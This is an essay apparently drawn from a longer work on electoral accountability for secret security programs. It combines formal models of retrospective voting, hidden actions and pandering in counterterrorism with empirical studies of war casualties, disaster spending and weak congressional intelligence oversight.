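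Suppose staying in office is worth 0.8 to an officeholder, measured in the same units as effort, and the target is 0.4. If conditions are 0.8, she makes an effort of 0.5, which is just enough to reach the target, because more would gain her nothing. If conditions are 0.4, she would need an effort of 1, which is more than the office is worth to her, so she does nothing and accepts defeat. She tries only when conditions are at least 0.5. If all conditions between 0 and 1 are equally likely, she tries half the time and voters get 0.2 on average. With a stricter target of 0.6, voters would get only 0.15, because she would try only a quarter of the time. They would also get 0.15 with an easier target of 0.2, because she would meet it three-quarters of the time but produce less each time.

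Even with the best target, voters in this example remove half of all incumbents, and every incumbent they remove had bad luck before she did anything wrong. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment with the same title as Ferejohn's paper, corrected part of the solution and showed that voters do better with targets that become easier over time, which get more effort out of the official early on.

Ferejohn also found that voters have less control with two parties than with many, because a party that loses can expect to return to office soon. They lose control completely if each voter considers only her own benefits. The incumbent then has to satisfy only the majority that demands the least, and voters compete to be in it by lowering their demands until they ask for nothing. They can avoid this by judging how the whole country has done. Security programs suit this kind of judgment because a missile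 defense that works also protects people who voted against it, although the jobs at the missile plant go to one district.

### Choosing better officials

All politicians are alike in these two models, so voters can use elections only to motivate them. Fearon argued in a 1999 essay that real voters mainly try to pick good types, meaning politicians who share their aims and have integrity and skill. An official's effort is in the past by election day, so a voter who thinks ahead will choose whoever she expects to do better next term, even if the incumbent deserves punishment.

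A simple game from *Influence over Elected Officials*, a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, shows how even a small advantage unrelated to effort can undermine the threat of removal. Office is worth 20 to the incumbent, making an effort lowers his payoff by 10, and each voter gains 5 if he makes it. If the challenger is exactly as good as the incumbent, voters can credibly threaten to remove him for making no effort, because they lose nothing by doing so. But if the incumbent is slightly better in some other way, worth 2 to each voter, they would each lose 2 by removing him and would not recover the missing effort. He knows they will keep him, so he makes no effort.

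The slides then add good politicians, who enjoy the effort, and bad ones, who dislike it. If a bad politician values office at 5 and the effort at minus 10, he will not make the effort to stay in office. Voters can then see that he is bad and replace him, provided the challenger is likely enough to be good. If he values office at 20, he makes the effort until the election, as a good politician would. Voters get a term of effort, but they learn nothing about what he will do once he no longer needs their votes. A stronger desire to stay in office therefore makes elections better at motivating officials but worse at showing voters which ones are good.

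Fearon noted that many voters like term limits. This would be odd if they thought only the fear of losing kept officials honest, since a term limit removes that fear.

Studies of mayors suggest that both effects are real. In 2001 Brazil began paying poor families nationwide to keep their children in school, and mayors helped decide which families got the money. Mayors could serve only two terms in a row, so only those in their first term could run again. Alain de Janvry, Frederico Finan and Elisabeth Sadoulet found that the average cut in the dropout rate was eight percentage points, and that first-term mayors cut it by about two points more than second-term mayors. The true effect of facing voters may be larger, because second-term mayors had more experience and had already won re-election, which should have made them better at the job.

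In Italy, Stefano Gagliarducci and Tommaso Nannicini compared towns just above and below 5,000 residents, the point at which mayors' pay rises. The better-paid mayors had more schooling, and their towns taxed and spent less per person. The difference was about the same among mayors who could not run again, so it probably came from who ran for office rather than from mayors' fear of losing it.

Results still matter to voters who want to choose good officials, because a bad result is evidence of a bad official. How much voters can learn from a result depends on how much results differ between good and bad officials.

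### War deaths and terrorist attacks

Military deaths are among the most visible results of any security policy. Karol and Miguel (2007), in *The Electoral Cost of War*, compared the change in George W. Bush's vote share between 2000 and 2004 across the fifty states and Washington, D.C., with each state's number of dead and wounded in Iraq. They estimate that casualties at the average rate, 3.39 per 100,000 residents, lowered his 2004 share by about two percentage points, though he still won the election.

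The five states with the highest casualty rates were Vermont, Arkansas, Montana, Wyoming and South Dakota, which have quite different politics. Karol and Miguel also found that casualties after the election, which could not have affected it, had no relationship to the vote. That makes it less likely that the states with many casualties were turning against Bush for some other reason. The effect of casualties on his vote was close to zero in the South and much larger in states he had lost in 2000.

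Deaths early in the war counted about as much as later ones, so voters' memories seem to have been longer than many studies of the economy suggest. But voters also had many reminders of a kind that a covert program doesn't produce. The Pentagon released the name, unit and hometown of each dead soldier, and Karol and Miguel's database searches found an average of 15 articles about each one in newspapers from the soldier's home state.

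The 2006 congressional elections followed a similar pattern. Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found in *Iraq Casualties and the 2006 Senate Elections* that Republican candidates lost ground in the states and counties with the most casualties, but generally not in those with few. The effect was modest. Musgrave found in *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* that a large increase in a county's casualty rate (two standard deviations) lowered a Republican incumbent's vote share by almost one percentage point. Christian Grose and Bruce Oppenheimer found that local deaths also hurt Republicans in House races.

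UC Davis' *War Casualties and the Presidential Election* lists five states with many recent casualties where Republican senators lost: Montana, Rhode Island, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Missouri. The list is weak evidence on its own, since some of those senators were in trouble for other reasons. But the Republicans lost Montana and Virginia by less than one percentage point each, so even a small effect from casualties could have decided both races and therefore control of the Senate.

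Voters punished the president's party for the war in the 2006 midterm elections. Bush replaced his defense secretary the next day, but two months later he announced he would send more than 20,000 additional troops to Iraq. Congress did not block the increase, and Bush could not run for another term.

Karol and Miguel compare states with each other, so their method misses, as they acknowledge, any effect the war had on Bush's support everywhere at once. If the war made the whole country rally behind him, it could have helped him on balance, as some other scholars believed. The effect of the war with Iran on the Republicans in the November 2026 midterm elections is equally hard to measure. They lost both houses of Congress, but the president's party usually loses seats at a midterm, and the national result does not show how much of the loss the war caused.

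Terrorist attacks also affect how people vote, but not always to the government's disadvantage. In "Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?" (2008), Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor used differences in when and where attacks happened in Israel to estimate their effect on elections. An attack in a locality within three months of an election raised the right-wing bloc's share of the vote there by 1.35 percentage points. The right was in power before some of these elections, so many voters were probably choosing the parties they expected to be tougher on terrorism rather than punishing the government for failing to stop it. In left-leaning localities, deaths elsewhere in the country raised support for the left. An official who expects such reactions cannot assume that preventing attacks will win votes or that failing to prevent them will lose votes.

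### Punishing bad luck

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters punish governments for misfortunes that no government could have prevented. In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks lowered President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They also found that droughts and floods reduce the vote for the president's party. If Achen and Bartels are right, an official can learn little about her own work from a bad election result.

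In "Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?" (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reexamined whether shark attacks hurt the president's party, using data on every fatal attack in American history and county election returns from 1872 to 2012. They found little systematic evidence that they do. The estimated effect in New Jersey shrank when they made the comparison in other reasonable ways, and a separate estimate for beach towns shrank when they corrected errors caused by changes in town borders. The original analysis was also likely to show an effect when they applied it to states and elections with no shark attacks.

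Achen and Bartels defended their conclusion, but Fowler and Hall have the stronger case on shark attacks, because the original finding came from one state in one election. The evidence on weather is more mixed. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) estimates that damage from natural disasters slightly lowered the incumbent party's vote, but the effect was not statistically significant.

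Retrospective voting can still work if voters sometimes punish officials for bad luck. In Ferejohn's model, voters cannot see what caused a bad result, so they remove some officials who were only unlucky. The threat of removal still motivates officials because effort improves their chances of re-election. It fails when luck decides nearly everything, because working harder then hardly changes those chances.

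### Relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra mainly asked whether voters reward governments for preventing harm or only for helping afterwards. They studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 American counties, along with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected the whole country.

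Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party an estimated 0.77 percentage points in a county, and about $27,000 of relief brought in one extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Disaster preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the following cycle, or $7.37 for every dollar. Including later years, each dollar saved about $15. These are averages, and the next project might save less if governments had already paid for the most urgent ones. Despite these returns, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on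 preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

Voters' response to disaster spending seems to have depended on who got the money. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not relief that paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Short memories do not seem to explain why voters ignored preparedness spending, because the results were similar when Healy and Malhotra counted only spending in the last year before an election. Confusion about who deserves the credit does not seem to explain it either, since voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

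Voters may still value preparedness when asked about it. In a 2022 study that the 2035 Initiative summarizes in *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor conclude that legislators underestimate public support for it. But when a flood never happens, voters have no event to remind them of preparedness, as a survey question does.

Voters have even less reason to reward safety work in a secret weapons program than other kinds of preparedness. Nobody receives a check from it, officials cannot describe it in a campaign speech, and success means that no accident happens.

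### When accidents are rare

Voters would have trouble rewarding the prevention of rare accidents even if they noticed every accident and reasoned perfectly about it. Suppose a government runs a dangerous weapons program that has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident in each presidential term if it is reckless and a 1 percent chance if it is careful. A voter who cannot see inside the program initially thinks it is equally likely to be reckless or careful.

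In a hypothetical group of 100 reckless programs and 100 careful ones, 95 of the reckless programs and 99 of the careful ones get through an average four-year term without an accident. After a term without an accident, a voter should therefore put the chance that a program is reckless at 95 in 194, or about 49 percent, barely below the 50 percent she started with. Five of the six programs that do have an accident are reckless, so after an accident she should put the chance at 83 percent. Her estimate would fall from 50 percent to 25 percent only after 27 terms in a row without an accident, or 108 years.

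The official in charge makes a different calculation. Suppose an accident would reduce her chance of re-election by 50 percentage points. Recklessness adds 4 percentage points to the risk of an accident, so it reduces her chance of re-election by 0.04 × 50 = 2 points on average. If it also lets her demonstrate a working weapon before the election, and that raises her chance by 3 points, she gains by being reckless.

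Voters cannot solve this by punishing accidents more harshly. An incumbent with a 60 percent chance of re-election has only 60 points to lose, but an accident would have to lower her chance by more than 75 points to outweigh the 3-point gain. The threat is weaker if the accident might happen after she leaves office. If half of the added risk falls on her successors, that risk lowers her chance of re-election by only 1 point. Many officials would be careful anyway because they don't want to kill people or ruin their reputations, but those motives don't depend on elections.

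The table compares this program with one that has small, common failures, such as late payments to veterans. Recklessness multiplies the chance of failure by five in both programs.

| | Rare, serious accident | Common, small failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance per term if reckless | 5% | 50% |
| Chance per term if careful | 1% | 10% |
| Belief in recklessness after a term without one | 49% | 36% |
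| Belief in recklessness after a term with one | 83% | 83% |
| Loss in re-election chance if it happens | 50 points | 10 points |
| Average cost of recklessness to the incumbent | 2 points | 4 points |

Voters punish the small failure only a fifth as severely, but the punishment is so much more likely that the threat of it deters recklessness twice as well. The expected punishment now outweighs the 3-point gain. Voters also learn more from a term in which nothing goes wrong.

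Retrospective voting can therefore work reasonably well for harms that are frequent, visible and recoverable. School dropouts in Brazil fit this description. War deaths fit it partly, because a country cannot undo them but can prevent more by ending the war. If voters mistakenly keep a bad government, they will see more bad results and can vote it out at the next election.

When an accident is rare and irreversible, voters may have only one to learn from. They can then remove the government responsible, and its successor may be more careful, but neither will undo the damage. Elections could have prevented the accident only through the threat of losing office, and that threat is weak because the accident was unlikely to happen before the next election.

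## How hidden choices distort electoral incentives

The official with the dangerous weapons program gained from recklessness because it let her show voters a working weapon before the election. Without an election, she would have had no such reason to be reckless. Economists call her choice between care and recklessness a hidden action because voters cannot observe it and can judge only its results. When officials' choices are hidden, an election can make policy worse, even if voters reason perfectly.

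Much of the formal work on this problem in security policy concerns counterterrorism, where voters know whether an attack has happened but rarely know what the government did to prevent one.

### Security that voters can see

A government can post guards at airports, where every traveler sees them, or it can pay informers inside terrorist groups, which works only if nobody knows. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita 2007) models how elections affect this choice. The model includes voters, a government and a terrorist organization. The government divides its resources between visible measures, each of which protects against one kind of attack, and hidden work that helps against all kinds. It may also want to keep some for its own purposes. The terrorists can switch to another kind of attack in response to a visible measure.

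Suppose airport guards would stop 80 percent of plots against planes, while informers, for the same money, would stop 30 percent of plots of any kind. If terrorists could attack only planes, the guards would be the better choice. But if they can bomb trains instead, the guards stop almost nothing and the informers still stop 30 percent. Voters who want to be safe should then prefer informers, but they can check only whether the government has hired guards, so a government that wants their votes hires guards.

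Bueno de Mesquita found that electoral pressure leads the government to put more into visible measures than is best for society. The problem is worse when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, and when the government cares less about preventing attacks than voters do. Voters can reduce it by making office more attractive, for example by demanding less from the government in other areas. This resembles Barro's result that paying politicians more strengthens voters' control over them.

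Elections may still improve counterterrorism, since a government that cares little about terrorism might otherwise hire neither guards nor informers. But they distort how it divides money between visible guards and secret informers. A government faces a similar choice in a weapons program, because voters are more likely to hear about a successful test launch than a redesigned safety valve.

### Going further than voters want

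In a newer formal model, elections distort policy even though the government is not selfish in this way. The incumbent and the voters weigh security against liberty identically, but the incumbent also wants to stay in office. He chooses how aggressive a counterterrorism policy to pursue. A more aggressive policy makes an attack less likely but restricts civil liberties more. Voters see only whether an attack has happened, not which policy he chose. Posner thought this was the one question left to them. They then choose between the incumbent and an untested challenger.

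An attack affects how people vote because it is evidence about the incumbent's competence, which nobody knows for certain, including him. Suppose he is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that under the policy voters expect, the risk of an attack is 10 percent if he is competent and 30 percent if he is not. If an attack happens, voters should lower their estimate of the chance that he is competent from 50 percent to 25 percent. If none happens, they should raise it to 56 percent. This reasoning is sound, but it gives the incumbent an extra reason to prevent attacks.

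A second example shows how much that reason changes his choice of policy. Suppose each unit of policy cuts the risk of an attack by 10 percentage points, and an attack does 10 units of harm. A unit of policy then prevents 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of harm on average. Policy also harms civil liberties, and at level p, a small increase does p units of harm per unit of policy. Voters would stop at p = 1.0, where a further small increase would do as much harm as it prevents.

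The incumbent also cares about keeping his job. Suppose he values office at 20 and an attack would cut his chance of re-election by 0.1. He then loses 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 if an attack happens, so he chooses p = 1.2. If an attack would cut his chance by 0.2, he loses 14 and chooses p = 1.4.

At 1.2, the risk of an attack is two percentage points lower than under the policy voters want, but the country is worse off by 0.02 units because the extra loss of liberty outweighs the extra safety. At 1.4, it is worse off by 0.08 units, so doubling the electoral penalty quadruples the damage.

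Voters know all this but cannot prevent it. If the incumbent quietly cut the policy from 1.2 to 1.0, voters would still expect 1.2, so he would get no credit for restraint. He would also face a higher risk of an attack that makes him look incompetent. Promising restraint would not help either, since nobody can check whether he keeps the promise.

An attack costs the incumbent more votes when voters care more about terrorism, because fewer of them will keep him for his tax policy. The effect of weight, one of the six conditions for control, depends on what voters can see. Caring more helps them influence a decision they can see, but it widens the gap between the policy they want and the one they get when they can see only whether an attack happened.

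American policy after September 11, 2001 roughly fits this pattern. Fear of terrorism was high, Congress gave the executive broad new powers, and agencies used their discretion to build surveillance programs in secret. Barack Obama voiced concern about civil liberties before the 2008 election, then as president renewed surveillance measures he had criticized. Electoral pressure could explain the change, but so could the secret intelligence about threats he began receiving in office. The model offers no way to distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that officials know no more about the threat than voters do.

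### Officials with different aims

The main objection to this model is that the threat of removal can only make policy worse, because an official who never had to face voters again would choose exactly the policy voters want. Voters still benefit from the election itself, which lets them replace an official who is probably incompetent. But the model implies that officials set the best policy in their last term, whereas in Barro's model that is when they take the most for themselves.

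The threat of removal can improve policy if officials do not share voters' aims. The table extends the example to two other officials. One values preventing an attack at 6, while voters value it at 10. The other agrees with voters about attacks but gives harm to civil liberties only half the weight they do. Voters want a policy of 1.0 in every case.

| Official | Policy with no election ahead | If an attack cuts re-election chances by 0.1 | If an attack cuts them by 0.2 |
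| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares voters' aims | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Cares less about attacks | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Cares less about civil liberties | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

As the electoral penalty grows, the official who cares too little about attacks reaches the policy voters want and then goes beyond it. The official who cares too little about civil liberties chooses twice the level voters want even with no electoral penalty, and any increase in the penalty moves him further from what they want.

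A surveillance program is probably closer to the third row, since most of the people who lose their privacy are strangers to the official who runs it. Safety in a weapons program may be closer to the second row, because an official with a deadline may care less about accidents than the people who live near the test site do. In that case, elections could help in principle, but the electoral penalty for a rare accident is usually too uncertain and distant to have much effect.

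### Doing the popular thing

In other cases voters see what an official chose but cannot tell whether the choice was right. The political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts studied this situation in "Leadership and Pandering" (2001). An official panders when he carries out a policy that voters think is good for them although he knows another would be better.

Their example, which Snyder (2011) recounts, is Earl Warren's 1950 campaign for re-election as governor of California, at the height of the McCarthy era. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear they were not Communists, though seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for University of California faculty. Shotts infers from Warren's later writings that he knew the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. But polls showed that the public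 was frightened and wanted laws against Communists.

Officials do not always pander. An incumbent can gain votes by choosing an unpopular policy if voters are likely to learn before the election that it was right. Shotts, who teaches at Stanford's business school, calls choosing the better policy against public opinion "true leadership". In the same model, an incumbent will sometimes choose a policy that is both unpopular and bad for voters, presumably gambling that it will make them look better informed than they are.

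In later work, Shotts and Scott Ashworth traced pandering to an uneven burden of proof. Voters re-elect an incumbent who chooses the popular policy unless they learn it was wrong, but re-elect one who chooses the unpopular policy only if they learn it was right. Suppose an official is 70 percent sure that the unpopular policy is right. If voters have a 90 percent chance of learning the truth before the election, his chance of re-election is 63 percent with the unpopular policy and 37 percent with the popular one. If their chance of learning the truth is 50 percent, the figures are 35 and 65 percent. If it is 5 percent, as it might be when the evidence is classified, they are 3.5 and 96.5 percent.

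President Eisenhower could not show voters the best evidence against the missile gap because it was secret. He resisted calls for a much larger missile program, but a president who could run again might have given in to them.

Better journalism usually reduces pandering, but Ashworth and Shotts found exceptions. If journalists sometimes make mistakes, an official may avoid a good but unpopular policy because he fears they will wrongly attack it. Snyder explains that an incumbent can be freer to do the right thing when the press criticizes him only on overwhelming evidence. Mistakes are especially likely in reporting on secret programs, because journalists must rely on leaks.

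### Decisions and results

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) showed that voters always do better if they can see the results of a decision, but not always if they can see the decision itself. In Prat's model, an expert wants to look able and has private information about what to do. If other people can see the decision, the expert may ignore that information and do what they expect an able expert to do.

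Prat's numerical example is abstract, but it could describe an intelligence chief who has to judge whether foreign factories make weapons. Half of them do. An able chief always recognizes a weapons factory but does no better than guessing on a harmless one. A poor chief guesses every time. The public and the chief both think the chief is equally likely to be able or poor.

If the public learns only whether the chief was right, the best way to impress them is to be right. The chief therefore follows the evidence and is right five times in eight. The public's estimate of the chance that the chief is competent rises to 60 percent after a success and falls to 33 percent after a failure.

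If the public also learns what the chief said, calling a factory harmless becomes risky for the chief. An able chief never misses a weapons factory, so a chief who misses one must be a poor one. Calling a harmless factory a weapons factory doesn't hurt a chief's reputation, because able and poor chiefs make that mistake equally often. Every chief therefore always reports a weapons factory. These reports are right only half the time, and the public learns nothing from them about which chiefs are able.

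This happens only when one verdict makes a chief look much more able than the other does. If able chiefs also recognized at least three in four harmless factories, it would again be in a chief's interest to follow the evidence. The public would then benefit from seeing the verdicts, because they would help it distinguish able chiefs from poor ones.

Prat also argued that publishing decisions is riskier when their results will stay hidden for a long time, because only the fear of being proved wrong stops the expert from doing what people expect. Open-government laws are often consistent with this. More than thirty countries had such laws when Prat wrote, and all of them allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Governments running secret programs can easily do the opposite and publish a decision while hiding its results, as when they announce a new weapon but classify the tests.

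In the model of counterterrorism and salience, voters do badly precisely because they see only results. This appears to contradict Prat's results, but the two models differ in how much harm the action itself does. A verdict about a factory does no harm in itself, so people care only about whether it is right. Mass surveillance does harm even when it works, and a year without an attack does not reveal that harm. If voters could see how aggressive the policy was, they would give the incumbent less credit for a quiet year, and he would lose most of his reason for going too far. Publishing decisions is therefore more useful for programs that do serious hidden harm than for expert judgments that events will soon test.

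### Losing the help of the public

The extra counterterrorism discussed so far has at least made attacks less likely, but Dragu and Polborn (2014), in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, showed that electoral pressure can make them more likely. Their model adds the communities where terrorists seek recruits and support. Members can report suspicious behavior or talk a neighbor out of violence. Like everyone else in the model, they want to prevent attacks, but repressive measures such as ethnic profiling and coercive interrogation make them less willing to help.

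The executive chooses in secret how repressive to be, so the community decides how much to help based on the level of repression it expects. The voter sees only whether there is an attack, and is less likely to re-elect the executive if there is.

In the earlier example, each unit of repression directly cuts the risk of an attack by 10 percentage points, and electoral pressure raises repression from 1.0 to 1.2 or 1.4. Suppose each unit of community help cuts the risk by 20 points, and the community gives 0.8 units less help for each unit of repression it expects. A unit of repression that the community expects then raises the risk by 16 points through lost help and lowers it by 10 directly, a net increase of 6 points. When voters punish attacks more severely, repression rises and attacks become more likely. The risk is 1.2 points higher with repression at 1.2 than at 1.0, and 2.4 points higher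 with repression at 1.4.

The outcome depends on how strongly the community reacts. If it gave only 0.4 units less help, the loss would be 8 points against a gain of 10, so electoral pressure would make the country safer. Under Dragu and Polborn's general condition, pressure backfires when the government's own measures achieve little, the community's help achieves a lot, and repression makes the community much less willing to help.

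A government that understands this cannot fix it by being gentler, because the community would not see the change and so would not respond. The government would only lose some of the protection its measures provide. A reputation for restraint is also hard to build, since secrecy hides lapses for years and elected officials have to think about the next election. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* (Dragu and Polborn, 2009), which makes an earlier version of the argument, found that acting first does not help either unless the community can observe the government's actions perfectly.

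A legal limit can solve the problem because the community knows about it. If the law holds repression to 1.0, the community expects less repression and helps more, and the risk of an attack falls. Dragu and Polborn found that even the executive can be better off under such a limit, since it gains more from the extra help than it loses from giving up some powers. They also found that greater electoral pressure no longer makes attacks more likely, provided someone adjusts the limit sensibly when voters demand more security.

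This answers a common argument for executive discretion, that a government facing voters will not use methods that fail. But the legal limit has to be credible. If people think the intelligence agencies break the law in secret, they will expect as much repression as before and will help no more than they did. The model therefore supports both the law and courts or other overseers who can check that the agencies obey it.

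Some evidence supports the assumption about cooperation. Dragu and Polborn cite surveys of Muslims in the United States and Britain in which the perceived legitimacy of counterterrorism was the main factor in willingness to help the police and other authorities. These surveys don't show that repression causes more deaths than it prevents, which would depend on the country and the measure.

### What governments do before elections

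In most of these counterterrorism models, attacks hurt the incumbent by assumption. Gassebner and colleagues tested this in a 2007 study of more than 800 elections in 115 countries between 1968 and 2002. Attacks that killed or injured nobody raised the probability of a change of government by 1.3 percent, while attacks with at least one casualty raised it by 20.3 percent. These are averages, and the effect varies widely between governments. In Israel, for example, attacks helped right-wing parties.

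If officials respond to electoral pressure, their security policies should change as elections approach. *Political Violence Cycles* tests this with data from 2000 to 2013 on Israel's closures of its checkpoints with the West Bank and on casualties in the Palestinian territories. As elections approached, left-wing governments became more dovish and right-wing governments more hawkish. *Electoral and partisan cycles in counterterrorism* (Aksoy 2018) found that in Western European democracies from 1950 to 2004, only right-wing governments stepped up action against domestic terrorism before elections.

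Both studies support the basic claim that elections change security policy. An upcoming election is not in itself a security reason to close a checkpoint. However, election timing is not wholly independent of security, because governments in many of these countries can call early elections. The Israeli evidence also covers only five national elections, so the finding about left-wing governments rests on very few cases.

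The studies fit less well with the idea that every incumbent goes too far. In the salience model, left-wing governments should also become more aggressive before an election, but in Israel they became less aggressive. In *The Partisan Politics of Counterterrorism*, Di Lonardo (2019) even predicted that left-wing incumbents would respond to terrorist threats more aggressively than right-wing ones, because they have to convince voters that they can be trusted on security. That prediction is about how governments respond to a threat rather than how they behave as an election nears, so the two studies do not directly refute it, but they give it little support.

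A simpler explanation is that governments were trying to please their own supporters, which is how *Political Violence Cycles* interprets the Israeli pattern. That would be close to pandering if the governments knew that another policy would work better, but neither study shows that they did. Pandering also requires voters to notice the policy. Israelis can easily find out that a checkpoint is closed, so closures are a visible measure, like the airport guards in Bueno de Mesquita's model. The data don't cover the hidden measures in that model, informers and surveillance. Researchers would need month-by-month records of secret operations to find out whether governments neglect these measures before elections or expand them beyond what voters want, and governments rarely release such records while anyone responsible is still in office.

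## Whether legislators stand in for voters

Voters may not need to see inside secret programs if the people they elect can. A member of Congress with access to classified reports can question an agency head, cut a budget or start an investigation, and must then face re-election. Presidents and agency heads also know that secrets sometimes come out, so they may avoid actions they could not defend in public. If legislators monitor a program and officials fear exposure, elections could restrain it even when few voters have heard of it. This is a better case for electoral control than any that relies on voters to judge the programs themselves.

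### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for a legislature to watch the agencies it funds. In police-patrol oversight, Congress "examines a sample of executive agency activities" on its own initiative (quoted in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*), looking for violations through hearings, audits and inspections. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to find out what an agency is doing and complain about it, and steps in when they complain.

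Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. When they patrol, they spend much of their time on decisions that bother nobody, whereas an alarm alerts a legislator to a constituent with a grievance, who will be grateful if she fixes it. Suppose an environmental agency lets a factory dump waste into a river. Local anglers notice dead fish, their association finds the permit, and they call their representative, who has never read the agency's files. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress may control its agencies quite well even if it rarely patrols.

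Secrecy disables most of these alarms. People under surveillance usually don't know it, and associations can't look up covert operations in public records. Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in 1992 that "We lack alternative sources of information and points of view" on intelligence budgets. Her article, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013) revisits, explains that the committee depended on the agencies for information about themselves. Few outsiders both had legitimate access to the programs and wanted to raise concerns about them. Contractors have access but little reason to complain about programs that pay them.

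Congress therefore has to patrol, but for about thirty years it hardly did. Before the Senate and House created their intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, it mostly trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. It began regular patrols only after journalists raised an alarm by reporting that the CIA had spied on Americans at home.

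### What re-election rewards

Creating the intelligence committees gave their members little reason to work hard on them. For *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart drew on interviews with more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and staff, nearly all of whom thought oversight was bad and getting worse. She also counted the hearings of fifteen congressional committees in five of the years between 1985 and 2005, and the intelligence committees held the fewest in every year but one. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. From 1985 to 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 241 for the Commerce Committee.

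Zegart blames elections for much of this. Iowa's senators, whatever their party, learn about farm policy because the state's farmers will reward them for it. No state has a comparable number of voters who care about intelligence, and few interest groups work on it. Of the 25,189 groups listed in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with any part of foreign policy. The former CIA director Michael Hayden told her that intelligence committee work never gets anyone "a bridge built or a road paved". Committee members also can't tell constituents much about their work.

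Few legislators arrive with any expertise in intelligence. Of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010, two had ever worked for an intelligence agency, whereas a third or more of the members of the armed services committees have typically served in the military. Bob Graham, who once chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that members usually needed half of their eight years there to learn the basics. The Senate abolished that eight-year limit in 2005. The House has limited members of its intelligence committee to four terms since 1977, and the limit was still in force when Zegart spoke to the political scientist Henry Farrell before the 2022 elections.

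Zegart thinks term limits on the intelligence committees last because they let members move on to committees that do more for their constituents. Many people defend the limits as a way to keep legislators from growing too close to the agencies, but Congress sets no such limit for the armed services committees, which face the same danger.

Members who do learn the subject still have trouble using Congress's control over money. The intelligence committees authorize programs, but the appropriations committees fund them, and an agency refused by one can ask the other. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV revealed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted twice to end a secret satellite program. The appropriators had kept funding it. The *New York Times* reported that the program's cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that the satellite could take photographs only in daylight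 and clear weather. The Senate rejected a proposal to let the intelligence committee control the money as well by 73 votes to 24, and all but one of the appropriators voted against it.

Zegart's counts of hearings and bills are weaker evidence than they look. Anderson (2011), in a review of Zegart's *Eyes on Spies*, notes that bad oversight can also involve plenty of hearings. Committees also do different work, since an intelligence committee mostly writes one large bill a year, while the Commerce Committee covers everything from airlines to fisheries. A committee may also hold few hearings because it is satisfied. McGrath, in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, argues that a committee doesn't need hearings when an agency already shares its preferences, and that the threat of a hearing can moderate an agency's choices. Intelligence officials call this "the threat of the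 green felt table".

Satisfaction probably explains only part of the inactivity. McGrath also found that hearings depend on a committee's expertise, at least when the committee disagrees with the agency, and the intelligence committees have little expertise. Satisfaction also doesn't easily explain why, as one staff member told Zegart, fewer than half of the members came in to read what the agencies sent them. Staff can't easily make up for this, because often fewer than ten have access to any one issue, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Even when a committee is inactive because it agrees with an agency, voters may not share its view.

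Anderson adds that a secret briefing can be politically risky for a legislator, who gets no public credit for asking good questions if the program goes well but shares the blame for having known about it if it becomes a scandal. Anderson thinks this gives presidents a reason to brief Congress fully, because doing so spreads the risk. That may improve the briefings, but it also gives legislators a reason to keep quiet about a program afterwards, since exposing it would reveal that they had known and said nothing.

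Because secret programs carry little weight in voters' choices, presidents have less to fear from voters, and legislators have little reason to watch presidents on the voters' behalf.

### When Congress pays attention

Zegart's evidence mostly concerns how Congress behaves in an ordinary year. Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, asked what happens when Congress takes an unusual interest. They studied covert regime-change operations from 1947 to 1989, in which the United States secretly tried to remove foreign governments.

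Early in this period, most members of Congress preferred not to know. In the 1950s the Senate voted 59 to 27 against Senator Mike Mansfield's proposal for an intelligence committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Mansfield raised the idea again with Eisenhower in 1960, after the Soviets shot down the U-2. Eisenhower refused, and every other congressional leader in the room agreed with him, including those from Mansfield's own party. Eisenhower approved more covert regime-change operations than any other Cold War president, although the Democrats controlled both houses for most of his presidency.

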